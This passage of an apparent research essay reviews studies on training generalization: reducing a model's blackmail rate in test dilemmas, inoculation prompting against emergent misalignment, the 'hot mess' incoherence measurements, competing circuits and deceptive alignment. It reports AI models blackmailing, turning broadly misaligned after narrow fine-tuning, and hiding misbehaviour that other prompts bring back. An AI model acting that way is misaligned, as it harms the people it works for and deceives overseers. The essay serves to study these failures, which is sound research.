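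The advice conversations carried over much better and gave the best overall result in the audit. This was despite a difference from the tests, where the model had to act. In the conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only talked. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why, also helped. In another experiment, these documents and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

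Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment from people who work on these models, not the result of a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the successes in *Teaching Claude Why* had not yet led to a general method.

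### Changing the winner with a prompt

Adding a sentence to the training data can change which solution a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began each training example with an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then tested the model without that instruction.

The simplest experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without added instructions, the model learned both habits. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" came before every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with ordinary letters.

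The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that had each made models misaligned: insecure code, answers that cheat at their task, and eccentric but harmless tastes in art and music. Training with the instruction sharply reduced general misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

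The meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction that described subtle errors in code worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and the instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated it against Spanish. The result was weaker in a parallel test with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

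Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. This is close to gradient starvation. Because the model can already follow instructions, the instruction makes the bad answers likely and leaves little error to strengthen a general tendency to misbehave, just as brightness left little error for learning the shapes of cats and dogs. The instruction also makes a conditional solution easier to learn, because the model can apply "only if told to be evil" by following an explicit sentence, whereas "only if medical" requires a judgment about every question.

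If so, inoculation may hide a behaviour rather than prevent the model from learning it. The inoculated models still gave misaligned answers, though rarely, and other instructions could bring the behaviour back. Tan and colleagues were surprised that a statement about the security of the model's code could do this, since the statement had not appeared in training and did not ask for misbehaviour. An inoculated model therefore needs testing with many different prompts, including ones that resemble the inoculation.

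### Why one change spreads and another doesn't

The probability a model assigns to its training examples could also help explain why training on bad advice changes it broadly while training on good behaviour often doesn't. A model trained to be helpful assigns a low probability to harmful medical advice, so each example produces a large error. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the dilemmas, and the first set of training answers came from Claude itself. Such answers produce little error, so a small local adjustment may be enough to fit them.

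Two details in *Teaching Claude Why* fit this explanation. Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions about its values so that it would write better-reasoned answers, then deleted the instructions before training on those answers. The trained model had to produce the same answers without the instructions, which is the reverse of inoculation. They also report that placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training reduced misalignment further. Tan and colleagues' account predicts a reduction, because the instruction should make good behaviour more surprising.

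These comparisons are confounded, because the answers with more reasoning also contained more to learn from. Surprise also cannot explain which solution a model learns, because Soligo and colleagues' narrow and general models trained on the same surprising medical answers and differed only in the penalty. A large error pushes a model to change, but the direction depends on what the model already represents and how easily it can use it.

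Kutasov and colleagues favour a different explanation, based on gaps in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. They argue that when the model faced a dilemma and had tools, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training improved its behaviour, even though the tasks never required the tools.

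This account also suggests why emergent misalignment looks so broad. The training examples and the usual tests are both short conversations, so a change learned from the examples can easily carry over to the tests. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on training and test questions. By one of their two measures, the shifts were more alike for questions whose representations had overlapped more before fine-tuning.

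The two explanations are compatible, but an experiment could separate them. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on good and bad answers to the same questions, choosing answers to which the model assigns equal probability before fine-tuning, and test every copy both in conversation and with tools. If the bad answers still changed behaviour more widely, surprise and gaps in coverage would not be enough to explain the difference, and the explanation would also have to include how the pretrained model represents misbehaviour.

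## Do competing circuits make more capable systems less coherent?

If training can leave rival circuits in a network, and larger networks have room for more of them, then more capable systems might behave less consistently. The hot mess theory of intelligence (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) makes the same prediction without relying on circuits. It proposes that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. If the theory is right, the failures of a superintelligent AI would look more like industrial accidents than the relentless pursuit of one fixed goal that many fears about such AI assume.

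Sohl-Dickstein first tested the idea with a small survey. Volunteers listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and machine learning models. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six different people ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal could explain their behaviour. None of them knew the hypothesis. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

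The raters disagreed widely about coherence, though, and Sohl-Dickstein points out that a clever agent's plans may look incoherent only because people don't understand them. A less coherent agent can also be more effective. If it has ten times the ability of another agent but applies half as large a share of that ability coherently, it is still about five times as effective.

### Consistent errors and varying errors

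Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these judgments with measurements. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error.

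Their coding tasks make the split easy to calculate. Each attempt at a task passes or fails a set of automatic tests. If a model passes a test in a share p of its attempts, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Suppose two models each attempt a task with five tests:

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
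| Always fails the same test and passes the other four | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test in 80% of attempts | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

In this example, error-incoherence is the chance that a new attempt will pass a test that an earlier attempt failed. This chance can rise even as the model improves. If the second model starts passing each test 95% of the time, its variance falls from 0.16 to 0.0475, but its error-incoherence rises from 80% to 95%.

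The post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* similarly objects that, by this measure, a model that is almost always right can count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The models answered difficult science questions, general knowledge questions and questions about behaviours such as self-preservation, and they also fixed software. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, but error-incoherence was also higher in longer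 attempts at the same question, even though long and short attempts were about equally accurate. On the coding tasks, total error rose with length too, so the result isn't the artefact in the example above.

The effect of model size was much less clear. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so error-incoherence rose, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". The evidence is therefore good for long tasks but weak for the original claim about intelligence.

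In a more controlled test, they trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a simple optimizer, a procedure that steps toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network ran for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target before they could reach it reliably. The networks always chose the most probable next symbol, so the variance came from differences between starting points rather than random sampling. The training data contained only one goal and one procedure, and small errors that build up over many steps could explain the result without any competing circuits.

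Hägele and colleagues measured only behaviour in all these experiments and say they did not explore the mechanisms behind it. They also warn that bias could dominate if developers train a model toward the wrong goal, because a more capable model would reach that goal more consistently.

### How competition would show up in behaviour

Given the same input and exact arithmetic, a fixed network adds up the same contributions from its circuits every time, so competition between circuits cannot by itself cause variance across repeated attempts. But it can give two answers such similar scores that chance determines which one the network produces.

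Suppose one circuit adds 5 to the margin of the right answer over a wrong one, and a competing circuit subtracts 4.8, leaving a margin of 0.2. If the network samples its answer from the two answers' probabilities, it is right 55% of the time, compared with 99% without the competing circuit. If the competing circuit instead subtracts 8, the network gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, so nearly all its error is bias. Errors are therefore less consistent when the circuits are evenly matched than when the bad one dominates.

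A single circuit that contributes only 0.2 would also be right 55% of the time. High variance can therefore come from two strong circuits in conflict or from one circuit with little evidence, and behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Why training might remove the conflict

One argument is that disagreement between circuits raises the loss. When two circuits support different answers to a training example, at least one supports a wrong answer, and the loss would fall if that circuit shrank. Ahuja and colleagues' experiment supports this argument. They found no word-order subnetwork when the training data included questions on which the two grammar rules gave different answers.

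But the pressure to remove a rival circuit is weak once the better circuit is strong. If the better circuit supplies a margin of 6 and the rival subtracts 1, the loss rises only from about 0.0025 to 0.0067. The network can also undo that increase by strengthening the better circuit, which leaves the rival intact.

A second argument is that two circuits for the same job require more parameter norm than one. Varma and colleagues showed that weight decay eliminates the less efficient circuit only under certain conditions. Language models also seem to keep several circuits for what people would call a single task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a model uses different circuits for different wordings of a task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, circuits carried over from one variant of a task to another in fewer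 than half of the pairs tested.

Even when neither of these circuits worked on the other's variant, the median overlap between their most important connections was 0.45, where 1 means identical. Extra circuits may add little norm if they share many of their parts, so the norm added by duplication is a weaker pressure toward coherence than it first appears.

The third argument is that broader training data expose more disagreements. Suppose two circuits disagree on one in 10,000 inputs of the kind used in training. A random sample of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing every disagreement, while a sample of 100,000 has only about a 0.005% chance. But more data of the same kind would never expose a disagreement that occurs only on other kinds of input. Variety matters more than quantity here, although moderate variety made training unstable in Qin and colleagues' experiments.

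Some evidence from large language models also suggests that coherence increases with capability. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% in the largest. This kind of coherence differs from the one Hägele and colleagues measured, and it may not extend beyond such choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models their stated preferred outcomes in return for better work. They conclude that coherent stated preferences are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model's behaviour elsewhere.

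### Why the conflict might survive

The main counterargument is that the loss cannot penalize a disagreement between circuits that never occurs in training. This premise has strong support in small networks, where rival grammar rules persisted as long as the training data were ambiguous. Weight decay may still remove one of the rivals, but not necessarily the one that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

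The argument predicts that larger systems will be less coherent only if they keep more conflicting circuits. Wider networks trained on modular addition did keep more frequencies, but the extra frequencies were redundant rather than conflicting.

Experiments with different random starts provide an indirect test. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much predictions differed across five runs at each size.

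The models' predictions became more alike between about steps 16 and 256, while the models learned how common each word is. The predictions diverged until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, and the smallest never did. If larger networks mainly used their extra capacity for an arbitrary selection of competing circuits, their predictions should have differed more. This evidence is limited because networks that all contain the same competing circuits could also make similar predictions, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

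The models' predictions of rare words, by contrast, were less alike at the end of training than at the start, even though their overall predictions improved throughout. This fits the premise that training determines less of a network's behaviour where examples are few.

### Does it matter what the network learned first?

A related debate in AI alignment concerns path dependence, or how much the result of training depends on the route taken. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) asked whether training would tend to produce a sincerely well-behaved model or one that behaves well only as a means to some other end, since the two would look the same during training.

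With high path dependence, the answer depends on what the model learns early and which later steps this makes easy. With low path dependence, training reaches essentially the same simple solution regardless of what the model learned first. Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence included McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies, as well as reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail under identical settings. The evidence for low path dependence included grokking, where the network ends up with the exact algorithm whatever it did before, and work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches particular solutions about as often as random sampling would among weights that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both possible, as well as a range of cases in between.

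Grokking provides mixed evidence. Nanda and colleagues' addition networks all learned the same algorithm, but with different frequencies. *Same features, different encodings*, which compares grokking with steady learning on three simple tasks, makes a similar distinction in its title. Varma and colleagues found that networks trained on the same amount of data could end with very different test accuracy, depending on whether they had previously generalized.

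*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a follow-up to Hubinger's talk, divides path dependence into several properties that may not occur together, such as differences between runs, the effect of early interventions and the survival of early circuits. Competition between circuits can increase path dependence, if an early circuit removes the gradient for its rivals, or reduce it, if a late circuit that handles more cases with fewer parameters replaces earlier ones. One commenter on the post argued that path dependence probably varies between training processes and that developers could choose how much of it they want. This seems more plausible than the same degree of path dependence in all networks, since weight decay and the training data can both change which circuits survive.

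*Commutator Memory* (2026) tested the effect of order by training language models on the same two data sources in opposite orders. A direction calculated from the original model's gradients identified which trained model had followed which order in 92% of cases across four models, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference in the weights faded with further training. The result shows that order can leave a difference in the weights, but not that the models had formed different circuits.

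Path dependence also doesn't determine whether a network is coherent. In some of Qin and colleagues' data mixtures, the winning grammar rule varied between the stable runs, but each of these networks behaved coherently. Conversely, a training process could produce the same pair of conflicting circuits in every run.

### Separating competition from other causes

A system can be inconsistent for several reasons other than conflict between circuits. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. But in *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), scores on repeated runs varied about as much at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable token, as at 0.7. Commercial services don't guarantee identical calculations each time, so even at temperature 0, small numerical differences may change which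 token is chosen when the top two are almost equally probable.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task is completed without error only 37% of the time. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on factual questions, asked either separately or in groups of five. In the grouped answers, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact to 30% on the fifth, and it was 24% after three wrong answers in a row.

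The same study comes closest to linking inconsistent answers to internal mechanisms. In four small models, the researchers switched off components to find which ones mattered for each answer. These components overlapped more when a model answered correctly both times than when it was correct only once. Measures of this similarity predicted with up to 78% accuracy whether the answers would match, compared with 50% for guessing. But this is only a correlation. A model may use different components because it is about to give a different answer, without two circuits competing.

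An experiment could separate these causes by changing one at a time while measuring how much the answers vary:

| Possible cause | Change | Expected result if this cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Always choose the most probable token, with exactly repeatable calculations | Repeated attempts become identical; differences between wordings may remain |
| Sensitivity to wording | Use one wording for every attempt | Answers vary less |
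| Accumulated errors | Restart every attempt from the same correct intermediate step | Later steps vary less |
| Circuit competition | Switch off the suspected rival and keep everything else the same | The right answer's margin rises and answers vary less |

The last test also needs a control in which researchers switch off random components. To check the claim about capability, researchers would repeat the test in networks of several sizes, some trained on ambiguous data and others on data that resolve the ambiguity. If competition makes larger systems less coherent, removing the rival circuit should reduce variation more in larger networks, mainly in those trained on ambiguous data.

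Small transformers that turn statements into questions would be a good place to start looking for competing circuits, because researchers already know which two rules to look for. The search would be harder in large language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the circuits current methods identify change when researchers resample the examples, and that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. Failing to find a competing circuit in a large model would therefore be weak evidence that it has none.
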